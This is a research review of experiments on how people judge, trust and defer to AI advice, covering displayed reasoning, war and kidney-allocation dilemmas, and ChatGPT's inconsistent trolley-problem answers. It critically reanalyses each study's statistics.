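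Across 265 texts, an identically worded answer won 57% of decisive votes when visitors watched it appear and 29% when it appeared at once. Visitors also described the instant version as less complete, more superficial and more often incorrect. But among answers that visitors watched appear, slower ones won no more often. The researchers could rule out a gain of more than about 1.4 percentage points for each doubling of the wait. Visitors were less likely to ask a second question when the first exchange was slow.

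One explanation is the "labour illusion", in which people value a service more when they can see work being done. Another is that text is easier to follow when it appears gradually. The votes can't distinguish between these explanations. Either way, the presentation of an answer changed how people judged its substance, which is a reason for caution about the ratings of thoughtfulness and completeness in other experiments. Those experiments usually gave people finished texts, which avoided this bias but also left out the gradual display that may make a real chatbot seem more thoughtful.

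### Showing the reasoning

Many chatbots now display some of their "thinking" before they answer. Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026), in *Watching AI Think*, tested a simple version of this with 234 people, who told a chatbot about a habit they wanted to change and a situation that had upset them. Some of the problems were partly moral, such as guilt about not spending enough time with one's parents. Before advising them, the chatbot showed some participants a statement about offering expert, evidence-based guidance, others a statement about empathy and support, and the rest no thinking.

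The expert statement raised scores for "understanding and trust" from 61.7 to 71.6 out of 100 (d ≈ 0.4), compared with showing no thinking. The empathetic statement had no significant effect on this measure. Only one of the scale's four questions was about trust, and the other three were about whether the chatbot understood the participant's goals, needs and intentions. The statements stayed on screen for five seconds, while the comparison group went straight to the advice, so the pause may have contributed to the increase.

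The displayed "thinking" only described what the chatbot intended to do and contained no reasoning about the problem. Yet one participant wrote that the chatbot "took some time to think through my problem and give a logical ...". A statement of good intentions and a short wait can evidently make people think a chatbot has deliberated.

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, used actual step-by-step reasoning and a moral task. Each of 800 online workers saw a picture and a description of a social situation, followed by an AI's reasoning and its verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable. Half the verdicts disagreed with the situation's label in the source dataset. The researchers left some of the reasoning intact and introduced errors into the rest. Participants said whether they saw an error, how much they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust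 the system to make similar judgments. The last question is closer to asking about delegation than about taking advice.

| Reasoning | Reported an error | Agreement, from 1 to 7 | Trust, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| A step left out | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| A contradiction added | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| A detail invented | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Trust and agreement had a correlation of 0.82. Park and colleagues conclude that people mostly trust the system when they agree with its verdict, whatever the quality of its reasoning. Myers and Everett also found that agreement was the strongest predictor of trust. But the reasoning mattered too, because adding a contradiction lowered trust by 0.9 points. The contradiction also lowered agreement, so some of the correlation may come from bad arguments reducing both.

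People were much worse at noticing missing steps, which were also the most common error in ordinary reasoning from six AI models. This is worrying for moral advice, where the missing step could be the consideration that should have decided the matter. The participants had also been asked to look for errors, so someone reading a chatbot's advice at home would probably notice fewer.

People had about 39% lower odds of reporting an error when the tone was confident rather than neutral, but their trust did not change, so measuring only trust would have missed this effect.

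Everyone in Park's experiment saw some reasoning, so the experiment can't show whether people trust a verdict more when it comes with reasoning. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) made that comparison in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, but with mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. They chose problems that participants would struggle to solve themselves. Each person judged eight AI answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for judging correctly.

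The researchers conclude that displayed reasoning makes people accept more answers regardless of whether they are correct. Their own figures only partly support this. They report how often people accepted right answers and how accurate their judgments were overall. Since half the answers were wrong, the percentage of wrong answers that people accepted is

$$\text{wrong answers accepted} = \text{right answers accepted} + 100 - 2 \times \text{accuracy}$$

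For the full reasoning this comes to 76.0 + 100 − 2 × 60.4 = 55.2%. The same calculation for each group gives:

| What participants saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| The full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

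The full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points but of wrong answers by only 2. Each group had 25 people and each percentage is based on about 100 judgments, so a difference of a few points could easily be due to chance. One-sided arguments are a clearer concern, because people found them persuasive but accepted more than half of the wrong answers when shown them. The summaries, which OpenAI, Google and Anthropic usually show their users, made little difference.

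The arguments for and against were the most deliberative of these explanations. People who saw them accepted 57.3% of answers, the same share as people who saw no explanation, but were somewhat better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This suggests that deliberative reasoning can help people judge an answer without making them more willing to accept it. The result may not apply to moral dilemmas, which have no answer key and on which people usually have an opinion before they see the AI's.

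### Wanting reasons and accepting them

None of these experiments compared trust in an AI with and without visible reasoning across both mild and severe moral dilemmas. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* compared reasoned with unreasoned advice on a sacrificial dilemma, but it measured the advice's influence on moral judgments rather than trust, and it did not vary severity.

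*Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) cites research by Lima and colleagues in which people expected AI to justify its moral judgments as fully as humans do. But a good justification may earn a machine less trust than it would earn a person. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), a study of how people judge fallacies, participants' trust in a commenter averaged 3.69 when the commenter was labeled human and 2.93 when labeled AI. The average was 2.83 when no source was given, so the human label seems to have added trust, much as Appiah's name did for his advice.

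Severity may therefore make people want more reasons without making them more willing to accept those reasons from a machine. A woman deciding whether doctors should take her father off a ventilator has more cause than someone deciding whether to skip a party to want a careful explanation, to check it, and to want a doctor who will answer for the decision. She might ask a chatbot to set out every consideration, find the answer excellent, and use it as a list of questions to ask at the hospital.

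## Advice on combat and organ allocation

In practice, military officers weigh soldiers' lives against civilians', and health services decide who gets a donated kidney. Researchers have studied AI in both settings, though with simplified versions of these decisions.

### A war dilemma with five answers

In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) studied 62 US military cadets with an average age of 19. For three months of a strategy course, each cadet worked in a simulated command centre with an assistant that gathered intelligence and checked targets. The researchers randomly assigned 41 cadets a humanoid robot assistant and the other 21 a human one.

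At the end of the course, the cadets considered an imaginary war and chose who would die.

| Option | Soldiers | Civilians | Total deaths, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All die | All live | 6 million |
| 2 | Most die | Most live | 6 million |
| 3 | Some die | Some die | 5 million |
| 4 | Most live | Most die | 5 million |
| 5 | All live | All die | 4 million |

Each cadet answered once without advice, again after their assistant recommended in writing that they minimise total deaths (option 5), and a third time after the same assistant recommended that they minimise civilian deaths (option 1). The robot and human assistants gave identical advice.

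Before any advice, 61% of the cadets chose one of the three compromises, and the median answer was option 2. After the advice to minimise total deaths, 30 cadets changed their answers, nearly all in the recommended direction, and the median rose to option 3. Cadets changed their answers about as often with the robot (20 of 41, or 49%) as with the human (10 of 21, or 48%). The groups are too small to show that the two advisers had equal influence. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 25 percentage points in the human's favour to 27 in the robot's.

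When the assistant switched to protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 cadets changed their answers again, and 16 of the 30 ended up where they had started. Tossell and colleagues call this a "moral rebound", in which people reassert their own norms, and say the other 14 changed their stance lastingly. But in the whole sample, 19 cadets finished more protective of civilians than they began, and only one moved the other way, towards minimising total deaths. At least 13 of the 14 had therefore moved past their starting point towards the latest advice, which looks more like compliance than a rebound.

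The experiment can't separate these explanations because every cadet got the two recommendations in the same order, and the later one was closer to what most of them had already chosen. It also had no control group that answered three times without advice, so some cadets may have changed their answers because being asked again made them think they had been wrong.

### How the cadets explained themselves

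The cadets also wrote down their reasons after each recommendation. The table shows the share who mentioned each theme.

| Theme | Robot, after "minimise total deaths" | Robot, after "protect civilians" | Human, after "minimise total deaths" | Human, after "protect civilians" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer deaths overall | 49% | 22% | 43% | 38% |
| Protecting civilians | 34% | 59% | 29% | 52% |
| Soldiers' duty to bear the risk | 15% | 29% | 14% | 29% |
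| Trust or distrust of the adviser | 20% | 10% | 14% | 10% |

Both groups described the same conflict between saving more people and sparing civilians, but they wrote about their advisers differently. Several cadets doubted that a robot could understand morality. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer". Another complained that it "only sees the end goal", much like people in earlier experiments who distrusted utilitarian advisers. Cadets who followed the robot's advice credited their own reasons, such as the lower death toll, rather than the robot's judgment. Those with a human adviser sometimes dismissed him ("He's an idiot"), but none questioned whether he was capable of moral reasoning.

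Only eight of the 41 cadets mentioned trust after the robot's initial advice, so few criticized it. Still, the robot-advised group expressed more doubt about their adviser than the others did, and they changed their answers about as often. We can't tell from their explanations why they changed, because a cadet who thinks officers shouldn't take moral guidance from a machine has a motive to find some other reason for having followed it.

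### What people want a model to capture

In the United States, a national registry matches donated kidneys to patients under general rules, so people make most of the moral choices when they write the rules. Keswani and colleagues asked 20 members of the American public to imagine helping a hospital committee write such rules. Participants said which facts about a patient should count, then chose between pairs of patients while explaining their reasoning. The researchers wanted to know whether AI models that learn people's values from such choices can also represent how people make the choices.

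Many of these models give each patient a score:

$$\text{score} = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n$$

Each *x* is a fact, such as the patient's number of dependents, and each *w* is the weight a person attaches to it. In this formula, a second child adds as much to the score as the first. One participant disagreed, thinking the suffering would be enormous whether one child or two lost a parent. Half the participants used thresholds or similar adjustments. For some, the weight of one fact also depended on the other facts, so that waiting time mattered more when the patients were otherwise alike.

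A more complicated formula could handle thresholds, but it would still not work well for people who haven't made up their minds. Four participants changed their opinions during the interview, and six expressed uncertainty about their judgments. One participant first called working hours irrelevant, then used them as a sign of how well a patient would live after the transplant. Another chose a patient and added, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." A dataset that records only the chosen patient omits these doubts and changes of opinion.

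Thirteen of the 20 participants thought AI could be useful in kidney allocation, and 17 wanted caution and substantial human oversight. Some hoped AI would be more impartial than people, and one looked forward to letting the computer do "the cold math" and not feeling guilty. Others feared that it would lack empathy or, as one put it, wouldn't "have my thought process".

### Nine models choose between patients

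*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025), presented at the FAccT conference in June 2026, tested how closely AI models' choices match people's. The researchers gave nine models kidney dilemmas that people had answered in earlier studies. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. All of them date from 2024 or 2025, so the results describe older systems.

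One test used 14 pairs of patients who differed in age, drinking habits or number of dependents, and each model went through the set 60 times. The models mostly agreed with the human majority when the patients differed only in age or drinking, but they disagreed with each other about dependents. When both patients were 32-year-old non-drinkers, one with a single dependent and the other with two, GPT-4o always chose the patient with two dependents, while Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the other patient in 92% of runs.

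Another test compared eight kinds of patient, who were 30 or 70 years old, drank rarely or heavily, and were either healthy or in remission from skin cancer. The 289 people in the original study tended to put age first, but other facts could outweigh it. Both DeepSeek models consistently favoured the younger patient, even a heavy drinker with a history of cancer over a healthy 70-year-old who rarely drank. Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash consistently chose the patient who rarely drank, whatever the patients' ages.

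Such a rule is called lexicographic because it works like dictionary order, which puts "azure" before "baby" whatever the later letters are. If nothing else can ever outweigh age, the decision involves very little weighing, even if a person deliberated before concluding that age matters most. *Who gets the kidney?* (Fetzer, 2026), Penn State's account of the research, quotes Hosseini as saying that chatbots "fixate on a single factor". This is too broad a description of the nine chatbots, since Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked the eight kinds of patient in the same order as people did.

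The models also agreed with people in cases where one patient had the stronger claim on every criterion. But in cases that divided people, most models often favoured the patient that the majority of people rejected. They gave more weight than people did to the hours a patient could work after the transplant, a factor most of Keswani's interviewees wanted to ignore.

Dickerson and colleagues also report that the models were far more consistent than people. In the 14-pair test, 17.3% of human answers went against the majority, compared with 0.2% to 6.2% for each of the eight models they list. However, the human figure measures disagreement among people, while each model's figure measures how often it departs from its own usual answer. One person answering 60 times might be consistent too. The researchers defend the comparison by arguing that a hospital or company would probably consult a single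 model repeatedly, so everyone would get that model's view. This is a good reason to worry about relying on one adviser, but it doesn't show that the adviser is overconfident in any particular case.

### The option to flip a coin

A better test of indecision gave the models a third option, to flip a coin. The human answers came from *Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020), in which 62 people chose the coin in 275 of 930 answers, or about 30%. The models hardly ever chose it, and even Claude 3.5 Haiku, which did so most often, chose it much less than people did. Reasoning before answering didn't make DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro noticeably more indecisive. Replacing the coin with statements such as "I need more information" had little effect on most models.

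Some of the human disagreement in forced choices may be indecision. When McElfresh and colleagues let people flip a coin instead of choosing a patient, 11% of the answers that named a patient went to the less popular one. Among another 60 people who had to choose, the figure was 17%.

But people don't always flip a coin because they are unsure what is right. McElfresh and colleagues note that they may do so because the patients seem equally deserving, because each has a different advantage, or because they don't want to "play god". People who flip a coin to avoid responsibility haven't necessarily thought harder than people who choose, so a good adviser need not aim for 30%.

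The models' reluctance may also be specific to coins. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) gave six models dilemmas from the Moral Machine, a set of cases in which a self-driving car must hit one group of people or another. The models could escalate a case instead of deciding it, and did so 68% to 100% of the time. Llama 3.3 70B, which was also in the kidney study, escalated nearly every case. The two studies used different dilemmas, but a model seems able to treat a moral question as unsettled when it has the option of passing it on. When a model has to choose, it tends to be firm. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes models' preferences in Moral Machine dilemmas as "almost deterministic" and people's as more graded.

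Dickerson and colleagues also tried to train four smaller models to express indecision, using human answers that included coin flips. After training, the models predicted what people would choose more accurately, by about 13 to 21 percentage points. They also began to choose the coin flip, but usually not in the same cases as people. More than 60% of their coin flips came in cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped.

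### People who stop saying "I don't know"

An adviser's firmness matters more if it makes the person asking less willing to admit uncertainty. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments that tested this with 3,132 people. The questions were factual, not moral, and asked about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers chose details that the AI would nearly always get wrong. Participants could decline to answer any question.

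| Experiment | Declined to answer, no AI | Declined to answer, AI available |
|---|---|---|
| 1a: live AI on request | 36% | 6% |
| 1b: recorded AI answers on request | 44% | 3% |
| 2: no money at stake | 17% | 1% |
| 2: money at stake | 21% | 2% |
| 3: no money at stake | 32% | 2% |
| 3: money at stake, with reminders | 41% | 8% |
| 4: AI answer always shown, no money at stake | 35% | 1% |
| 4: AI answer always shown, money at stake | 39% | 7% |

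In the second experiment, average confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100 when AI was available. This suggests that the drop did not occur simply because people now had something to write down and lost no money by guessing. Across the experiments without payment for accuracy, the share of correct answers fell from 27.5% to 9.2%, so some people must have given up answers they would otherwise have got right.

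Where money was at stake, participants gained ten cents for a right answer and lost ten for a wrong one. In the third experiment, this made them consult the AI less often, for 4.5 questions out of six instead of 5.3. Yet those who could consult it still did worse:

$$\text{average result per question} = 10 \text{ cents} \times (\text{share right} - \text{share wrong})$$

Without AI, 27% of answers were right and 32% wrong, for an average loss of half a cent. With AI, 16% were right and 76% wrong, for an average loss of six cents.

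The participants may have been reasonable, since they couldn't have known that the researchers had picked questions the AI would fail, and a chatbot might well seem a good source on films. It is also untested whether people would stop declining to the same extent if the AI were usually right. The result may not apply to moral questions, on which people often have a view before they ask. Marcoccia and colleagues expect the effect to extend to any subject on which an AI readily gives a confident answer, but they tested only films.

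### How a firm answer can hide a close decision

Someone who deliberates about two patients should learn which has the better claim and also how close the decision is. A verdict states only which patient comes out ahead. One of the formulas that McElfresh and colleagues use to describe human choices shows what goes missing:

$$P(\text{flip a coin}) = \frac{e^{\lambda}}{e^{\lambda} + e^{g} + e^{-g}}$$

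Here *g* is the gap between how much a person values giving the kidney to one patient and to the other, and *λ* reflects how readily that person flips a coin. If *λ* is 1, the person flips a coin about 58% of the time when the patients are tied and 12% when the gap is 3. An answer of "Patient A" with no explanation could come from either case.

A justification should convey a model's doubt about its choice, but it can list every relevant consideration without doing so. *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm* (2026) quotes a model's reasons for giving a kidney to a 50-year-old rather than to patients aged 80 and 90. The model acknowledged the older patients' good health and commitment, then concluded that the 50-year-old had the most years to gain. This reads like deliberation because it mentions both sides before reaching a verdict. The model put a probability of 0.8 on its choice, but its explanation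 didn't express the remaining doubt. A second AI agent repeated much of the same reasoning and raised the probability to 0.9.

Fluent writing can make the omission harder to notice. A person who is unsure tends to pause, change direction or ask for more information, as Keswani's interviewees did. A chatbot can write equally polished paragraphs about easy and hard cases, so readers who take polish as a sign of careful thought may also assume the question is settled. Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that fluent answers lower people's threshold for feeling they know enough to respond, though their experiments can't distinguish this from simple trust in the AI.

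A firm answer is appropriate when one patient has the better claim on every count, but an answer can sound just as firm when it depends on something irrelevant. When Dickerson and colleagues described the same two patients in the opposite order, Claude 3.5 Haiku switched its preferred patient in about five of the 14 pairs. Someone who asked only once about one of those pairs would have seen a definite choice, with no sign that it depended on the order.

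## Whether people weigh the reasons or defer to the adviser

An adviser whose verdict depends on which of two patients is mentioned first does limited harm if people check its reasons before agreeing, but people who agree just because it gave an answer will adopt an arbitrary verdict as their own. ChatGPT also gave inconsistent moral advice soon after its release. *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023) used this inconsistency to test whether people would follow contradictory advice.

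### Contradictory advice on the trolley

In December 2022 the researchers asked ChatGPT, in several wordings, whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, starting a new conversation each time. ChatGPT sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it, and the researchers kept three answers of each kind.

They then recruited 1,851 US residents, who each read the switch or the footbridge version of the trolley problem along with one of the six answers. Some participants learned that the answer came from ChatGPT, and others read that it came from a human moral adviser. In both dilemmas and under both labels, people accepted the sacrifice more often after reading an argument for it. In the footbridge case, the advice reversed the majority view. The label made no significant difference, though it came close in the footbridge case (p = 0.054), where the human adviser appeared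 to influence people more.

When the researchers asked participants whether they would have made the same judgment without the advice, 80% said yes. Many of them were probably right, since plenty of people already have a view on the trolley problem. But the researchers had assigned the advice at random, so the judgments that participants said they would have made on their own should have been about the same in every group. Instead, they differed in much the same way as the actual judgments did. Some people had evidently adopted ChatGPT's view and believed that it had been theirs all along. Only 67% thought that the other participants would have made the same judgment without advice.

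The researchers analysed only the 767 people (41%) who correctly identified both who had advised them and what the advice was. They had committed to this rule in advance, but it may have inflated the effect. People who agreed with the advice may remember it better than those who dismissed it, so the rule may have removed more of the people who weren't persuaded.

The experiment also had no group without advice, so it can't show whether the arguments for the sacrifice, the arguments against it, or both influenced people. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) included such a group. Of 111 Japanese adults who got no advice, 50.5% approved of pulling the lever in the switch case and 22.5% approved of pushing the man in the footbridge case. Another 1,814 people each answered one of four questions, including these two, after reading advice written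 by GPT-4 and attributed to either ChatGPT or an expert. The advice shifted judgments in the switch case but had no detectable effect in the footbridge case (p = 0.31).

Ikeda's groups had about 113 people each, which should have been enough to detect an effect as large as the one in the American experiment. The difference in results could come from the country, the wording of the advice, or the fact that Ikeda did not exclude people who might have misremembered the advice. Ikeda suggests that decisions based on negative emotions are harder to influence. People who often second-guess their decisions were easier to sway, by either ChatGPT or an expert, but trust in AI was unrelated to how much the advice influenced people.

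### Taking the reasons away

In these experiments the advice always came with an argument, so people could have been responding to the argument or just to the recommendation. To distinguish the two, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl ran a preregistered experiment with 1,269 people, which they reported first in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* and then in the journal version, *Justification optional* (2026). Each participant faced one sacrificial dilemma. Some saw a screenshot in which ChatGPT either gave only a recommendation or also defended it briefly, while others got the advice from a human moral adviser.

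People accepted advice no more readily when it came with reasons, whoever gave it. The researchers suggest that people use advice as an easy escape from a dilemma, and that chatbots worsen this general human weakness by making advice so easy to get.

People who follow advice given without reasons may be deferring to the adviser, but they may also be supplying the reasons themselves. The main reason for sacrificing one person to save five is that more people survive, which people can see without being told. A bare "yes, it is acceptable" might prompt someone to look for a reason, and they would find this one immediately.

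### An uncle, a laptop and a philosopher

*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) is the most thorough attempt to separate deference from reflection. A person can do both at once, accepting a verdict partly for its reasons and partly because of who gave it.

Landes and colleagues looked for two possible signs of deference: advice working better when it comes from a better adviser, and a bare recommendation working as well as a reasoned one.

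In the first study, 189 participants in the UK read six everyday dilemmas. In one, a man has promised to sell his old laptop to his uncle for $200, then finds he could get $300 online. For each dilemma, GPT-4o had written four sentences of altruistic advice (keep the promise) and four of egoistic advice (take the money). Each participant read only one kind of advice, attributed to either ChatGPT or "Frederick Shields, who holds a PhD in philosophy". They then marked what the person should do on a 100-point slider.

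People who read egoistic advice answered about 13 points closer to the egoistic option than people who read altruistic advice. This gap differed by an estimated 2 points between advice labeled as human and advice labeled as AI, with a margin of error of about 11 points either way. Landes and colleagues conclude from the lack of a significant difference that the human and the AI were equally persuasive. The study was too small to establish that, because the margin of error is nearly as large as the 13-point effect of the advice.

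Participants rated the philosopher as more trustworthy than ChatGPT when both gave altruistic advice, but not when both gave egoistic advice. They also rated the quality of the egoistic advice at 39 out of 100, compared with 79 for the altruistic advice.

### An adviser with a record of nonsense

In the second study, 490 people first gave their own view of a dilemma and then tried "AdviceAI", which was presented as a new system that needed their feedback. It was actually GPT-4o, with instructions that differed between participants. Half of them got sensible answers to their questions, and the rest got answers that only looked useful. For example, when one person asked about teammates who weren't doing their share, the answer recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plant.

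The participants noticed. On a scale from −50 to 50, they rated the sensible version's advice at 38 and the absurd version's at −33. AdviceAI then gave everyone a sensible piece of advice on the original dilemma, taken from the first study, and they answered the dilemma again. The published regression coefficients imply these average shifts, where a positive number is a move towards the altruistic option:

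| Advice on the dilemma | After sensible earlier answers | After absurd earlier answers |
|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | +6.2 | +11.5 |
| Egoistic | −17.6 | −17.6 |

The absurd answers did not reduce the adviser's influence. The gap between the two kinds of advice was 24 points after sensible answers and 29 points after absurd ones. Allowing for the margin of error, the absurd answers can't have reduced the gap by much more than 5 points. Compared with the first study, this is much stronger evidence that influence doesn't depend on what people think of the adviser.

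Landes and colleagues report an average change of 18.5 points, but this counts movement away from the advice the same as movement towards it. Based on the figures in the table, the average shift towards the advice was about 13 points.

People may also have revised their opinion of AdviceAI when it finally gave a sensible answer. Their rating of the absurd version rose from −33 to about 1, still far below the 31 for the sensible version. They said they would be less willing to follow its advice in future, although they had just changed their answers as much as everyone else.

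The size of these shifts may not be typical of everyday dilemmas. Landes and colleagues chose the laptop dilemma and one about a used car because the advice had made a clear difference to both in the first study. In three of that study's six dilemmas, advice that people thought came from ChatGPT had made no significant difference.

### Good reasons, no reasons and fortune-telling squirrels

The third study tested whether the reasons had persuaded people. The 663 participants went through the same procedure with the sensible version of AdviceAI, which advised them all to take the egoistic option. Some got the same reasons as before. Others got a neutral restatement of the dilemma instead of reasons, to keep the length similar. The rest got absurd reasons, including that laptops can become sentient and feel underappreciated if sold for only $200, and that fortune-telling squirrels favoured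 the higher price.

| Support for the egoistic recommendation | Average move towards it |
|---|---|
| Good reasons | 9.9 |
| The dilemma restated, with no reasons | 6.9 |
| Absurd reasons | −6.9 |

Landes and colleagues do not report the figure for good reasons separately, but it can be calculated from the combined average for the first two groups, which fell from 25.3 to 16.9 on a scale from −50 to 50. The difference between good reasons and no reasons was not significant, and they conclude that people were deferring to the recommendation.

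This conclusion depends on the size of the effect the study could have missed. The two groups contained 443 people, and the published F statistic for their combined shift of 8.4 points was 65.67. From this we can estimate how much individual changes varied, and then the standard error of the difference between the groups:

$$\text{standard deviation} \approx 8.4\sqrt{\frac{443}{65.67}} \approx 21.8$$

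$$\text{standard error} \approx 21.8\sqrt{\frac{1}{220}+\frac{1}{223}} \approx 2.1$$

The good reasons added about 3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −1 to 7, so they may have added nothing or doubled the effect of a bare recommendation. Reliably detecting a true difference of 3 points would have required about 830 people in each group instead of 220. The result shows that a recommendation can move people without supporting reasons, but it doesn't show that reasons are useless.

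The comparison also has the same problem as the trolley experiment. The most important reason for the egoistic option, selling the laptop online, is the extra $100, and the restatement mentioned both prices. Participants in the "no reasons" group could therefore have weighed that reason.

When the reasons were absurd, people moved away from the recommendation by about as much as others had moved towards it. Landes and colleagues urge caution because they had not predicted this effect. If the effect is real, people read the advice and reject it when something is obviously wrong. Together with the second study, it suggests that people judge each answer separately, because nonsense in the answer itself made a difference but nonsense in an earlier answer did not. The researchers think that people ask only whether the advice "seems good enough".

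Deference is a slightly odd word for this, though. Deferring usually means relying on someone's authority, and the people in the second study relied just as much on an adviser they thought was poor. They may instead have been glad of an excuse. Most participants initially leaned towards keeping the promise, but some of them presumably wanted the extra money, and for them "take the $300" could work as permission, whoever said it and whatever reasons they gave.

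### A robotic voice and six strangers

Another experiment, reported in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026), found that explanations matter a great deal. It adapted Solomon Asch's 1950s studies, in which people went along with a group that gave obviously wrong answers. The researchers, from a laboratory at the Russian bank Sberbank, gave 165 people 18 moral dilemmas, most of which asked whether to let one person die to save five. In 12 of the dilemmas, participants heard an answer that went against accepted moral norms before giving their own.

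One group joined a video call with six other people, who worked for the researchers and gave the same scripted answers. Another group heard a synthetic voice that they believed was an autonomous AI. Some of them heard only its verdict, while others also heard a sentence or two about an ethical principle, such as minimising harm. A control group answered alone. Each group had about 41 people.

Participants rated each action from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 5 (absolutely necessary). The researchers measured how far these ratings were from a set of reference answers and counted a smaller distance as more conformity.

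| Source of the answers | Average distance |
|---|---|
| AI, verdict only | 1.56 |
| AI, verdict and explanation | 1.23 |
| Six people | 1.12 |

The explanation made a large difference to the AI's influence (d = 0.80). The sample was too small to show that the AI with an explanation matched the human group, as Venerina and colleagues conclude from the lack of a significant difference between them. The human group could have been ahead by as much as 0.3, which is about the size of the explanation's effect.

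The measure has a more serious problem. The paper says the reference answers came from the control group, who heard no advice. If that were true, staying close to them would mean resisting the AI, and the result would be the reverse of the one reported. The paper also describes the advice inconsistently. It calls the advice deontological (based on duties rather than outcomes) in one place, but its example of an explanation recommends the option that saves more lives. Interviews with some participants do support the published conclusion. People who heard only verdicts described ignoring the AI, and one called it "simply a soulless machine". Those who heard explanations were more likely to describe reconsidering. The reported direction of the main result is probably correct, but it needs a clearer replication.

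In the human group, 56% of spoken answers differed from people's private written answers, compared with under 3% in both AI groups. People told interviewers that they had often agreed with the strangers to avoid standing out, whereas agreement with the AI seems to have been sincere.

People who sincerely agree with an adviser may still be deferring to it. One participant who heard the explanations said the AI had treated a case as ambiguous because everyone involved was in the same position, while the participant had considered it "categorically wrong". This participant seems to have been weighing a reason. Another said of the AI, "He probably has all these moral norms uploaded into him". For that person, the explanation may have served mainly as proof of expertise, which is a reason to defer. An explanation can increase an adviser's influence in either way, so greater influence alone doesn't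 show that people weighed the reasons.

### Choosing an adviser for its reasons

People might care about an adviser's reasons when choosing whom to consult, even if those reasons do little to change their minds afterwards. To study this, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues gave 121 people in the US and UK a questionnaire about their values and then eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to attend a close friend's birthday or prepare for a presentation at work (*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, November 2026).

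For each dilemma, participants saw replies from three AI advisers. The researchers used each person's questionnaire scores to decide which value mattered more to them and which option fit that value. Someone who cared more about kindness than achievement would presumably go to the party. Participants then chose the adviser they would want to ask about a similar decision.

| Adviser | Example | Share of choices |
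|---|---|---|
| Matches the person's values but not the expected verdict | Stay home, because you can't be a good friend if you overextend yourself | 40% |
| Matches both | Go, because being there shows you care | 31% |
| Matches the expected verdict but not the person's values | Go, because it will strengthen your reputation | 29% |

Park and colleagues conclude that people prefer an adviser who shares their reasons but reaches a different decision. They suggest that people want advice partly to consider alternatives, and find an alternative more appealing when it reflects a value they hold.

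A simpler explanation fits the numbers just as well. The researchers never asked participants what they would do in each dilemma and only inferred it from the questionnaire. Someone who values kindness may still think that this particular presentation matters more than this party. Suppose that people chose purely by verdict, and that in a share *q* of cases they favoured the option that their values hadn't predicted. Only one adviser recommended that option, while the other two would split the remaining choices:

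$$q, \qquad \frac{1-q}{2}, \qquad \frac{1-q}{2}$$

If nobody was paying attention to the reasons and *q* is 0.40, the shares would be 40%, 30% and 30%, almost exactly what the researchers found.

Comparing the two advisers who gave the same verdict is the clearest test of whether reasons matter. The one whose reasons matched the person's values led by 1.9 percentage points, which wasn't significant (p = 0.54). The researchers also wrote a fourth reply for each dilemma, with the unexpected verdict and the other value, but participants didn't see it. Including it, and asking people for their own verdict first, would show whether they really prefer a challenge based on their own values.

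The same participants then considered using the advisers for new tasks, such as screening job candidates or responding to an apology, without seeing what the advisers would say. They no longer preferred the adviser that had given the unexpected verdict. They could also decline to use any adviser, and did so 12% of the time when the adviser would only give advice and 38% when it would act for them. The six tasks were the same in both cases, so people were more reluctant to delegate than to ask for advice, but these results don't measure how much the advisers influenced them.

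### Why the results differ

Three experiments compared the influence of an AI's advice with and without reasons:

| | Dilemmas | Advice without reasons | Measure | Effect of adding reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krügel and colleagues, 2026 | One sacrificial dilemma | A bare recommendation | Judgment after advice | None detected |
| Landes and colleagues, third study | Two everyday dilemmas | A recommendation of similar length | Change from the person's first answer | About 3 points out of 100, not significant |
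| Venerina and colleagues | Mostly sacrificial dilemmas, 12 with advice against accepted norms | A shorter spoken verdict | Distance from reference answers | Large (d = 0.80) |

These results could be reconciled if people check whether advice seems good enough. Selling a laptop to the highest bidder is a bit selfish but easy to understand, so people would accept that recommendation without an explanation. A voice that repeatedly gives shocking, unexplained answers about who should die seems broken. One of Venerina's participants assumed that the AI "has not been fully trained yet". Adding a sentence about minimising harm would make the same answers seem intentional, even to someone who didn't examine the argument.

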